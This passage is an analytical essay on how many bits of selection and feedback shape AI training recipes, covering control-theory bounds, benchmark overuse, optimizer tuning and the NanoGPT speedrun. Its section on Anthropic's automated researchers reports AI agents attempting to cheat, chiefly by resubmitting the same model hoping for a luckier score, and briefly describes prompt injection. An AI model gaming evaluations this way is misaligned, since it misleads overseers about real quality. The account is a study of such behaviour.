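Designers use only a tiny part of this. An engineer who reads the hundred conversations may conclude that the training data lacks the company's refund policy. Most of the conversations showed her the same fault, and she used them to choose one fix out of perhaps 30 that she would have considered. That is at most 4.9 bits, or 98 bits over 20 rounds. The number 30 is a guess, but the number of options limits the total whenever it is smaller than the number of cases the feedback could distinguish. Transcripts help because they contain the bits she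 needs, while even a very precise score wouldn't reveal that the refund policy is missing.

### What feedback adds to acting blind

Control theory has a general result on the value of feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system in an uncertain state and a controller that acts on it to reduce the uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the state, while a closed-loop controller looks first. Their theorem is:

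entropy reduction with feedback ≤ largest entropy reduction without feedback + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here *X* is the initial state, *C* is the controller's choice of action, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

In their example, the state is 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both values are equally likely and the controller can't observe the state, neither action reduces the uncertainty. A controller that observes the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It has observed one bit and removed one bit of entropy. A controller with a third action, "set to 0", could do the same without observing the state. A team has such an action if it can fix a fault without checking whether the model has it, for example by adding the refund policy to the data regardless.

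The proof takes only a few steps. *Proof Explained*, which calls the two kinds of policy "blind" and "sighted", derives the result from conditional entropies along these lines:

1. Take all the cases in which the controller chooses one particular action. Within that group it behaves like a blind controller, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than the best blind controller could.
2. Averaged over the actions, the same limit applies to the entropy that remains once the action is known.
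3. Learning the action had already reduced the uncertainty about the initial state by *I*(*X*;*C*) bits, by the definition of mutual information.
4. The final entropy for someone who doesn't know the action is at least as large as for someone who does. The total reduction is therefore at most the blind maximum plus *I*(*X*;*C*).

For recipe design, *X* would be the unknown faults of the current model and *C* the change the engineers make. If the redesign removes some number of bits of uncertainty beyond what any blind change could, the engineers must have learned at least that many bits about the faults. The theorem covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points to a corresponding result for repeated actions, but that result concerns physical entropy. Measuring uncertainty by entropy also ignores quality, since a change that reliably produces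 the same bad model reduces entropy just as much as one that reliably produces a good model.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the theorem, takes the first term on the right of the inequality as the blind maximum over all possible starting distributions, because an action that does little on average may do a lot once an observation narrows down the state. This maximum can exceed what the best blind policy achieves in the team's actual situation, so feedback can improve on that policy by more bits than the team observes.

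John Wentworth asked whether observing *n* more bits lets a system exert at most *n* more bits of optimization. In his setup, someone gives the system a random goal, and the bits of optimization are the information about that goal that an onlooker could recover from the outcome. When a controller can only flip the state or leave it alone, observing one bit lets it exert exactly one more bit of optimization, as he conjectured.

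The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen it gets a million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds about a million. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their blind maximum includes the case where the password is already certain.

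Wentworth then guessed that observing one bit can at most roughly double the optimization. A blind system can always guess the bit, be right half the time and get half the benefit. The rule can't be exact, because in the flipping example one observed bit raises the total from zero to one. Other participants saw no reason for any fixed limit. One objected that the lock gets its power from whoever built it, since a switch between two prepared paths only chooses one of the two.

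Both views apply to training. Suppose an engineer finds that a script has swapped the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data. If she had thought this as likely as not, she has learned one bit, and acting on it changes almost everything the model does. The bit only distinguished between two recipes, and the training data supplied the rest of the information that shaped the model. The ceiling of 2^(*mk*) recipes still holds because it limits how many recipes feedback can distinguish, not how much the resulting models can differ.

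### How far feedback can inflate a score

Feedback also lets a designer fit a recipe to the luck of one test. Daniel Russo and James Zou proved a limit on the resulting bias, the average amount by which the chosen candidate's score overstates its true quality:

bias ≤ σ × √(2*I*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the luck in a single score, if the luck is normally distributed, and *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between the scores and the choice. When a team picks from 20 fixed candidates, *I* is at most ln 20, so the bias is at most 2.45σ. This agrees with the bound of √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations for best-of-*n*. The formula also holds when the designer writes each recipe after seeing earlier scores instead of choosing from a fixed list. In that case, the feedback bits limit *I*.

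Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved a closely related bound for learning algorithms and their training data. Applied to a test with *N* independent questions, each marked right or wrong, it limits the bias to √(*I*/(2*N*)). With 1,000 questions, the limits are:

| What the designer learns from the test | Feedback (bits) | Largest possible average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 fixed models scored best | 4.3 | 3.9 |
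| In each of 20 rounds, whether the new model beat the previous one | 20 | 8.3 |
| In each of 20 rounds, ten pass-or-fail results | 200 | 26 |

These bounds are worst cases. A designer who is trying to fix the refund problem rather than exploit particular questions will usually inflate the score much less. Using new questions in every round removes the bias from the latest score, because earlier feedback contains no information about which recipes will get lucky on unused questions. Neither bound covers a test that measures the wrong thing, because the bias is zero when a recipe raises the true average score, even on a poor test.

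### Automated researchers at Anthropic

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner document a redesign loop in unusual detail. They assigned five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and the leaking of private information. The agents spent up to 48 hours on each problem changing how a small open model was trained. They produced 1,601 methods, about 160 per problem.

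In each round, an agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results and code, ranked a few ideas, and wrote up the best one. After another AI system checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark, the program reported how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. It also reported a combined score and a pass-or-fail result for general ability.

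With about 150 scored methods for a problem, the log-count is 7.2 bits. The ceiling from feedback is much higher. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, and a score on 200 right-or-wrong questions has 201 possible values, or 7.7 bits. Four such scores and the verdict give about 32 bits per method, or 4,700 bits for the whole search. Roughly 3 of the 7.7 bits in each score reflect the model's quality and the rest are luck, which lowers the total to about 2,000 bits. The five agents read one another's results, which spread the same bits among them but added nothing to the total. Anything the agents learned by running the model themselves would be extra.

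They used only a small part of this on the choice of method. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on one published technique, so the general approach came from the literature rather than from the scores. In a separate set of runs on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families. A free choice among eight families would be worth 3 bits per method. By the second half of those runs, the variety was about 0.4 bits, so feedback can't have contributed more than that to the choice of family. Feedback did clearly affect the method in the main runs on jailbreaks and on overconfident answers. Around the midpoint, the agents switched from imitating good answers to learning from pairs of better and worse ones, because the second approach was scoring higher.

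The results improved on all ten problems. In the deception run in Anthropic's summary, the best method closed 82% of the gap, and the average over several runs was 85%. For each problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never used. Chen and colleagues point out that the top scores include some winner's curse. If 150 equally good models were each expected to answer about half of a 200-question test correctly, luck alone would put the best about 9 percentage points above the average.

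Some agents tried to exploit this luck. The researchers found 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the resubmissions reached the top three for its problem.

A set of restricted runs on sycophancy shows that the number of candidates explains little. The agents proposed at least 150 methods in every run, but the parts of the recipe they could change differed between runs.

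| What the agents could change | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Anything | 26.4% |
| Any data, with fine-tuning that also trains the model to match its own word probabilities | 18.7% |
| Public data only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |

The agents in the last row proposed the most methods and did worst. Each row is a single run, so the small difference between the last two rows may be chance, but the gap between them and the first two is large. What the designers could change mattered far more here than another bit or two of log-count.

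Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and rates them from 1 to 10 (worst). For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the untrained model scored 8.7. The median method among those that passed the ability check and improved the benchmarks scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. Going from the median to the winner took several bits of selection and accounted for 0.4 of the 6.6 points gained. For deception, the winner did no better than the median. This is weak evidence because they tested only four methods on each of two problems, but it suggests that most of the gain came from a generally sound approach and little from picking the top scorer.

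The evidence that feedback itself helped is weaker. In one test on sycophancy, the researchers stopped the five agents from seeing one another's results, though each agent still saw its own scores. The best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differ by more than this gap. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an earlier automated agent reduced safety failures more than baselines that did not adapt to results.

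The loop also produced a failure that the bounds on bias don't cover. When a team of agents worked from a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. The agents had seen no test questions, so they can't have memorized any, but they had found a method that works on that style of test.

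### Recipes written without feedback

Counting candidates can also underestimate selection. Suppose an experienced engineer writes a recipe from what she knows, trains one model and ships it. The log-count is log₂ 1 = 0, and the project also provided zero bits of feedback. Yet if only one in a million of the recipes a novice might write would work as well, hers represents 20 bits by Yudkowsky's formula. His example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is that someone randomly reordering the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, although Shakespeare didn't need that many.

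The engineer's 20 bits come from earlier projects, textbooks and other people's failures, none of which appear in her run log. The figure also depends heavily on how we imagine the novice. *Selection vs Control*, an essay that distinguishes searching through options from steering a process as it unfolds, notes that the unoptimized baseline is less clear for a controller. In best-of-*n*, the rejected candidates provide a baseline, which a single recipe lacks.

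In the Anthropic study's direct test of such recipes, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers received no scores and could not revise their ideas. On deception, six of the ideas closed 20% of the gap on average. But Anthropic also states that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which means the best human recipe closed between 60% and 70% of the gap. Picking that recipe out of six accounts for at most 2.6 bits, and the rest came from what its author already knew. It also used the same central idea as the agents' winner, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

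Prior knowledge was not enough on three of the seven problems that people worked on, where no human recipe both improved the combined score and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a fair contest, since the agents could revise their recipes and the humans could not. That difference is useful for counting bits of selection, because the human results show roughly how far recipes can get without feedback.

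### Selection, prediction and breeding

The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behavior guided toward an outcome by predictions from behavior selected for achieving it, and adds that most real cases are mixtures. The team that ships the best of 20 seeds is only selecting, since it doesn't need to know why the winner invents fewer refund policies. The team that reads transcripts and adds the missing policy is acting on a prediction about the cause. If the prediction is right, the fix should also work for customers whose questions were not in the test. There is less reason to expect that from a change the team kept only because the score went up.

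The log-count leaves out ideas rejected before training. One objection is that predicting which idea will work is also a form of selection. An engineer considers several fixes, imagines their results and keeps the most promising. Anthropic's agents do this visibly when they rank a few ideas and train only the first. Counting the rejected ideas would add only about 2 bits if an agent ranks four, and it would not explain why all four were sensible.

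Predictive designers also accumulate changes by selection. The agents' methods became more complicated during every search. The more complicated methods had higher scores, largely because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Some added parts probably survived only because they were in a winning recipe.

Selective breeding is another mixture, and some writers on AI alignment prefer it to natural selection as a comparison for training. Breeders, like developers, decide which behavior to reward and in what surroundings. They bred dogs to live with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The comparison suits the outer loop best when a team keeps the top models of each round and makes variants of them. It fits redesign less well, because a breeder must wait for a useful mutation, while an engineer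 who finds a fault can change the recipe directly.

The comparison fits the inner loop worse still, because gradient descent doesn't keep a population and discard the worst members. Defenders of the comparison answer that each update can be seen as choosing the best of all the small steps available from the current weights. Even on that view, nobody trains or scores the other steps, so there is no count of candidates to take the logarithm of.

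## Selection of methods across laboratories, papers and benchmarks

A team that trains one model and ships it has a log-count of zero, but most of its recipe comes from methods that other people tried, compared and published. Its optimizer, architecture and training-data filter were all chosen over alternatives in other laboratories. The team's run log doesn't record this selection. To estimate it, one has to decide which methods competed, how many were adopted and how people judged them.

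### Defining the pool of methods

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ten others. If those eleven were the whole pool and the field adopted one, the choice involved at most 3.5 bits of selection. Defining the pool differently changes this figure. In the table, the numbers after the first row are invented for illustration.

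| Pool | Methods tried | Methods adopted | Upper limit on selection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizers in one comparison | 11 | 1 | 3.5 |
| All published optimizers | 200 | 1 | 7.6 |
| All published optimizers, with several in regular use | 200 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Published and unpublished optimizers | 2,000 | 1 | 11.0 |

What counts as one method also matters. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as an update rule plus the list of settings the user tunes. Wen and colleagues searched over eight settings of AdamW. A user could tune or fix each one, so AdamW alone would count as up to 256 optimizers under this definition.

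Researchers rarely publish methods that failed, so nobody knows the number in the last row. If they publish a share *s* of the methods they try, counting only the published methods understates the log-count by log₂(1/*s*) bits. The gap is 3.3 bits if they publish one method in ten.

The error grows when a method builds on earlier ones. AdamW was developed from plain gradient descent in three steps: momentum, which carries part of each update into the next; Adam, which also adjusts the step size for each weight; and AdamW itself. Each step kept the earlier idea and added to it, so the bits add up as in staged selection. If each step was a choice among 20 published proposals, the total is at most 13 bits. If 180 unpublished proposals also competed at each step, the total is at most 23 bits. A rival that would replace AdamW instead of building on it belongs in the same pool as AdamW and doesn't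 add a step.

The selection criterion is the hardest part to define. Wen and colleagues list ten new optimizers with claimed speed-ups over AdamW, nine of them by a factor of two or more. Few developers of large models have switched, and the main exception is the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2. If developers had chosen by published speed, they would have dropped AdamW. They may have preferred a method they knew or doubted the claims. The 3.5 bits in the first row therefore don't measure selection for the fastest optimizer.

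Data filters raise the same problem. The researcher Andrej Karpathy matched a benchmark score of the largest GPT-2 model using fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. OpenAI had trained that model on about 100 billion tokens. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong post, warns that the filtered text may simply resemble that benchmark. OpenAI had also probably repeated the same text many times, and part of the saving came from avoiding this.

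Every project that uses AdamW inherits the same bits from the field's selection of that optimizer, so those bits can't explain a difference between two such projects. A team that takes the field's standard recipe as its base distribution should count them as zero.

### How much luck a shared test allows

Researchers compare methods mostly on public test sets, which thousands of people reuse. If enough methods compete, some will score well because they happen to suit those questions. This effect has a simple limit when researchers fix *n* methods before seeing any scores and test them on *N* items marked right or wrong.

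1. For a single method, the probability that the score exceeds the true accuracy by ε or more is at most e^(−2*N*ε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the *n* methods is at most *n* times as large, or *n*·e^(−2*N*ε²).
3. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the largest gap we should expect:

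gap ≤ √( [ln *n* + ln(1/δ)] / (2*N*) )

Without the confidence term ln(1/δ), the formula becomes √(ln *n*/(2*N*)), which is also an upper bound on the winner's average gap. This bound is the Xu–Raginsky bound for a choice from a fixed list.

ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs. For a million methods (about 20 bits), the formula gives a gap of about 1.2 percentage points, or 1.3 with a 5% risk of error. A trillion methods (about 40 bits) would raise the gap only to 1.7 points. The size of the test matters far more. With 500 questions, the gap can reach 8.3 points for only 1,000 methods.

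The derivation assumes that nobody chose a method after looking at earlier results on the same test. If people did, the method depends on the test items, and the first step no longer holds. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a simple adaptive strategy can produce a gap of around √(*k*/*N*) after *k* models. For example, someone could submit random answers many times, keep the submissions that score above chance and combine them by majority vote. With 500 models and 50,000 items, the gap is about 10 points, compared with 0.8 under the bound for fixed methods. Real researchers do look at earlier results, so we need evidence to tell which figure is closer to practice.

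### Replacing the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested models from a decade of research. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

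The ImageNet drop is about ten times what the bound allows for a million fixed methods. Either researchers had adapted their methods to the old photographs, or the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between a model's score on the old test and its true accuracy on images of the old kind.
- The distribution gap is the difference between its true accuracy on the old kind of image and on the new kind.
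- The generalization gap is the luck in the new test, which is about 1 point at most for 10,000 images.

A single model's drop in accuracy on the new test could come from adaptation to the old test or from harder images, but comparing many models can separate the two. Each further point of accuracy on the old test brought about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models came after more years of tuning on the old test, so if that tuning had mostly fitted the old photographs, each further point should have brought less than a point on the new test.

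Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were harder. They had asked crowd workers which photographs showed a given object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the photographs workers selected most often, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original photographs' selection rates. The choice of correctly labeled images can therefore move scores by more than the 11.8-point drop. The study can't rule out a loss from adaptation that is the same for every model.

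Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a test without this complication. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data while they work, and their scores on a private part decide the final ranking. Kaggle normally splits the data at random, so both parts contain the same kind of item. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. The table shows the four largest of these that used plain accuracy. The bound uses the number of submissions and omits the confidence term.

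| Competition | Submissions | Public test items | Bound for fixed methods (points) | Public minus private score, top tenth of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.9 | About 1 point |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 4.0 | About −1 point |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.3 | Near zero |

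Competitors reacted to their public scores for months, so the bound for fixed methods wasn't guaranteed to hold, but only the insurance competition came near it. The speech competition had the most room for luck because its public test set was small, yet its top submissions did slightly better on the private data. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to small test sets or non-random splits. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items as protection.

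Mania and colleagues offer one reason why reuse did so little damage. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When models make the same mistakes, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, so the best score gains less from luck. At an accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.59 between the luck in two scores. By the formula for similar candidates, luck should add about 0.6 points to the best score among a million equally good models, instead of the 0.9 points expected if their errors were independent.

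They also calculated how many fixed models researchers could test on ImageNet and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The simple bound guarantees this for only about 550 models, because it has to cover an accuracy of 50%, where scores vary most by chance. An exact calculation at an accuracy of 75.6% raises the number to 257,397. Accounting for the similarity between models multiplies it by about four, which is 2 bits. If some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, the number reaches about 100 million. The errors aren't quite independent, since models also share errors on hard images.

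Similarity protects the test but also lowers the effective number of candidates in the pool.

These 2019 results are for classifiers trained on fixed datasets, and the situation for language models is less reassuring. A language model's training text may include the test questions, which raises its score even without selection. Many tests are also short. With 1,000 fixed methods and the 30 mathematics problems in Hochlehnert and colleagues' shortest test, the bound is 34 points, which is too loose to be useful. Their retests of models trained by reinforcement learning suggest that some published scores do reflect this kind of luck.

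Changes in the test data matter for language models too. The prompt-injection method found by Anthropic's automated researchers failed on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of attack, which may be the main reason it failed. A larger test set with the original kinds of attack would not have revealed the failure.

### Better methods or better tuning

A method's score depends on how well it was tuned, and inventors usually tune their own method more than the one they hope to beat. Suppose a new optimizer is exactly as good as the old one, but its inventors try 64 random settings for the new one and 4 for the old one. All 68 runs are equally likely to be the best, so the new optimizer wins with probability 64/68, or 94%. A journal that publishes only methods that beat the old one would therefore accept 94% of equally good methods tuned this way, which amounts to 0.09 bits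 of selection.

Choi and colleagues showed that a change in tuning can reverse published rankings. Ashia Wilson and others had earlier found Adam worse than plain gradient descent on every task, but they tuned only the learning rate and how it decreased during training. Choi and colleagues also tuned Adam's other settings, including ε, a small constant that keeps the algorithm from dividing by zero. When ε is very large, Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum, so with thorough enough tuning it should never do worse than momentum, and in their experiments it never did. Most papers leave ε at its default value, although some successful projects have used values up to eight orders of magnitude away.

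According to Wen and colleagues' summary, Schmidt and others similarly found in a 2021 comparison that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speed-ups.

Wen and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the loss, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. They did this at several model sizes and amounts of training data, and used the results to estimate the best settings for their largest models. To measure each optimizer's speed, they calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

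"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that many earlier papers had compared their optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. The usual baseline took its settings from GPT-3. Changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, as large a speedup as had been claimed for most of the new optimizers. Soap was one of the few whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to the measured result.

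With equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times. The speedup did not improve benchmark results at that size. Models trained with Muon, one of the fastest new optimizers, averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though this extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested.

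The field did find better methods, but they were less of an improvement than the papers suggested. The fastest optimizers all multiply gradients by matrices instead of adjusting each weight separately, and on small models they stayed ahead of the others when all were tuned equally. Among them, Muon was best with moderate amounts of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times the usual amount. A parallel study by Semenov and others ranked Muon below an optimizer called Mars, and Wen and colleagues attribute this ranking mainly to smaller batches. Any count of the bits used to select a fast optimizer should therefore state the model size, the amount of data and the batch size.

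### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight H100 processors, and their model has to reach a fixed prediction error on a standard set of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest GPT-2. Each new record builds on the code of earlier ones and anyone can read the changes, so people can trace many generations of selection and redesign.

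METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times. In June 2026, Wang (2026) announced a time of 77.34 seconds in a social media post, which would raise the speed-up to about 35 times.

The early changes saved the most time. According to the list in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a better learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions cut the time to 31.4 minutes. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed for the speedrun, cut it to 24.9, and by the tenth record it was 7.8. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later changes, each saving roughly half a second to four seconds.

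The first record is the starting code, so there were 76 improvements. If each record holder tried one change and would have kept the old code had it failed, each improvement was a choice between two versions, so the total is at most 76 bits. If each record took ten attempts, the limit is 263 bits. The records don't show which figure is closer, because contributors don't have to report failures. METR calls this survivorship bias. Contributors also studied earlier code and results before designing their changes, so feedback bits apply here too.

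Much of the selection took place outside the speedrun. With help from an AI system, METR's analyst sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale the directly taken ideas account for about 55% of the total speed-up and the inventions for about 14%. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

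AI systems had contributed to four of the records by March 2026. One of them, described in *Aster* (2026), reduced the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. Another, Station, found that the compiled code had not been applying one of the settings, an error that people had missed for months. METR notes that the systems' developers didn't disclose how many attempts failed or how much people had guided the work.

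Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports the missing number of runs for one part of the competition, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Two AI agents made roughly 10,000 runs over about two weeks, using 14,000 processor-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result.

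The agents made many successive choices over the 10,000 runs and built on human records throughout. A single choice among all 10,000 runs would have been worth up to 13.3 bits. When Prime Intellect required the agents to propose new ideas instead of recombining known ones, they couldn't improve on the baseline. The agents also kept some useless changes through earlier rounds of selection. Late in the search, Prime Intellect had the leading agent remove components one at a time and readjust some settings, which saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

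The speedrun selects methods for speed at one small model size, but a laboratory that adopts them wants speed at a much larger size. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares training curves at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and finds similar gains at both, slightly larger for the small model. It also reports that Jordan, who founded the competition, doesn't expect some of the changes to work at larger sizes. For example, a learning rate that suits a 90-second run may be useless for a three-month run.

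Muon itself has been used to train much larger models. Kimi K2 uses a variant of it, and METR lists GLM-4.5 among the models trained with Muon. This shows that large developers consider it worth using, but not how much it saves them. Wen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the advantage shrinks as models grow, but they stop at 1.2 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 are hundreds of times larger.

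## How much information gradient updates put into a model

Pope argued that the outer loop hardly matters next to training, but he was comparing their computing power. Making the same comparison in bits requires an estimate of how much information gradient updates put into the weights. Yudkowsky's formula is impractical here because it would require drawing random weights until some matched a trained model. Four other estimates are the surprise in the training data, the storage capacity of the weights, the area under the loss curve and, for models trained on rewards, the information in the rewards. They can differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the same model because they put limits on different quantities.

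### Surprise in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is the token's surprise in bits. A token given a probability of one in eight has 3 bits of surprise, and a token the model was certain of has none.

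Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives typical values for the number of bits needed to specify the next token, given a model's predictions. An untrained model starts at roughly 16 bits, the number needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A model that has learned only how common each token is would need about 11. Once pretraining is well under way, the context makes the next token much easier to predict, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of the run.

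*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens as an example of current practice. At 3 bits per token, the total surprise is 45 trillion bits.

This total is an upper limit on how much information about the text the weights can contain. Someone who trained an identical model alongside the original could use its predictions to decode the whole text from a message of 45 trillion bits. Since that many bits are enough to send the text, no model can learn more than that from it. Training on the same text a second time doesn't raise the limit.

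The real amount is far lower, because much of the surprise is noise. A model may predict that the next word means "large" but be unable to predict whether the writer chose "big" or "huge". The surprise at that word counts toward the total, although the model learns almost nothing from it.

### How much the weights can store

The finished weights also have a limited capacity. To measure it, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random data, which contain no patterns and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to write out the dataset using the trained model's predictions, and subtracted this from the known total to get the amount the model had memorized.

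As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then leveled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters. Across all the models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the file added very little capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter overall. They describe their measurements as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

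At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. This is an extrapolation, because such a model is hundreds of times larger than any in the random-data tests. The strict ceiling is the size of the model file, which is 128 billion bits if each weight takes 16 bits.

Other experiments give lower capacities. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented facts instead of random strings and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when training showed each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the estimates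 of 2 and 3.6 as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from 96 runs of a test modeled on the random-data experiment. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these figures give capacities from about 6 to 31 billion bits, so the number of bits per parameter depends heavily on the kind of model, the data and the training.

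Even if the weights can hold 29 billion bits, that is only one bit per 520 tokens of training text, so more than 99.9% of the surprise in the data can't be in the finished model. When Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and began to learn general patterns.

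Ord uses GPT-4 to check his figure of 3 bits per token. He assumes about a trillion parameters, stored in 30 trillion bits, and 10 trillion tokens of training data, which gives 3 bits of weights per token. The match is less convincing because he counts all the bits used to store each parameter, including those that aren't usable. At 3.6 usable bits per parameter, GPT-4 could hold about 0.36 bits per token, roughly an eighth of Ord's figure.

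### The area under the loss curve

Another approach is to ask how much the loss fell during training. If the model started at 16 bits per token and ended near 3, it must have learned something that made the text easier to predict. A method called prequential coding turns this into a number of bits:

1. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models.
2. The sender encodes the next piece of text with the model's current predictions. The length of the message equals the loss on that piece.
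3. Both then train their models on the piece, so the two models stay identical.
4. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses during training.
5. With the trained model from the start, the receiver could have got the same text in a shorter message. The difference is the estimate of the information in the model.

As a formula:

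information in the model ≈ sum over tokens of (loss during training − loss under the final model)

On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this area to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity. They look for the program that gives the shortest description of a dataset within a fixed computing budget, counting both the program and the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the length of the program alone. The area is large only when the loss falls steadily for a long time, so epiplexity is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where the loss falls at once and stays flat.

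We can calculate the area if the loss follows a scaling law, a formula for how it falls as the amount of data grows. Suppose that after *D* tokens the loss is still δ bits above the level it would reach with unlimited data, and that this excess shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−β). The average excess over the whole run is then δ/(1 − β). Subtracting the final excess δ and multiplying by the number of tokens gives:

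area = β/(1 − β) × *D* × δ bits

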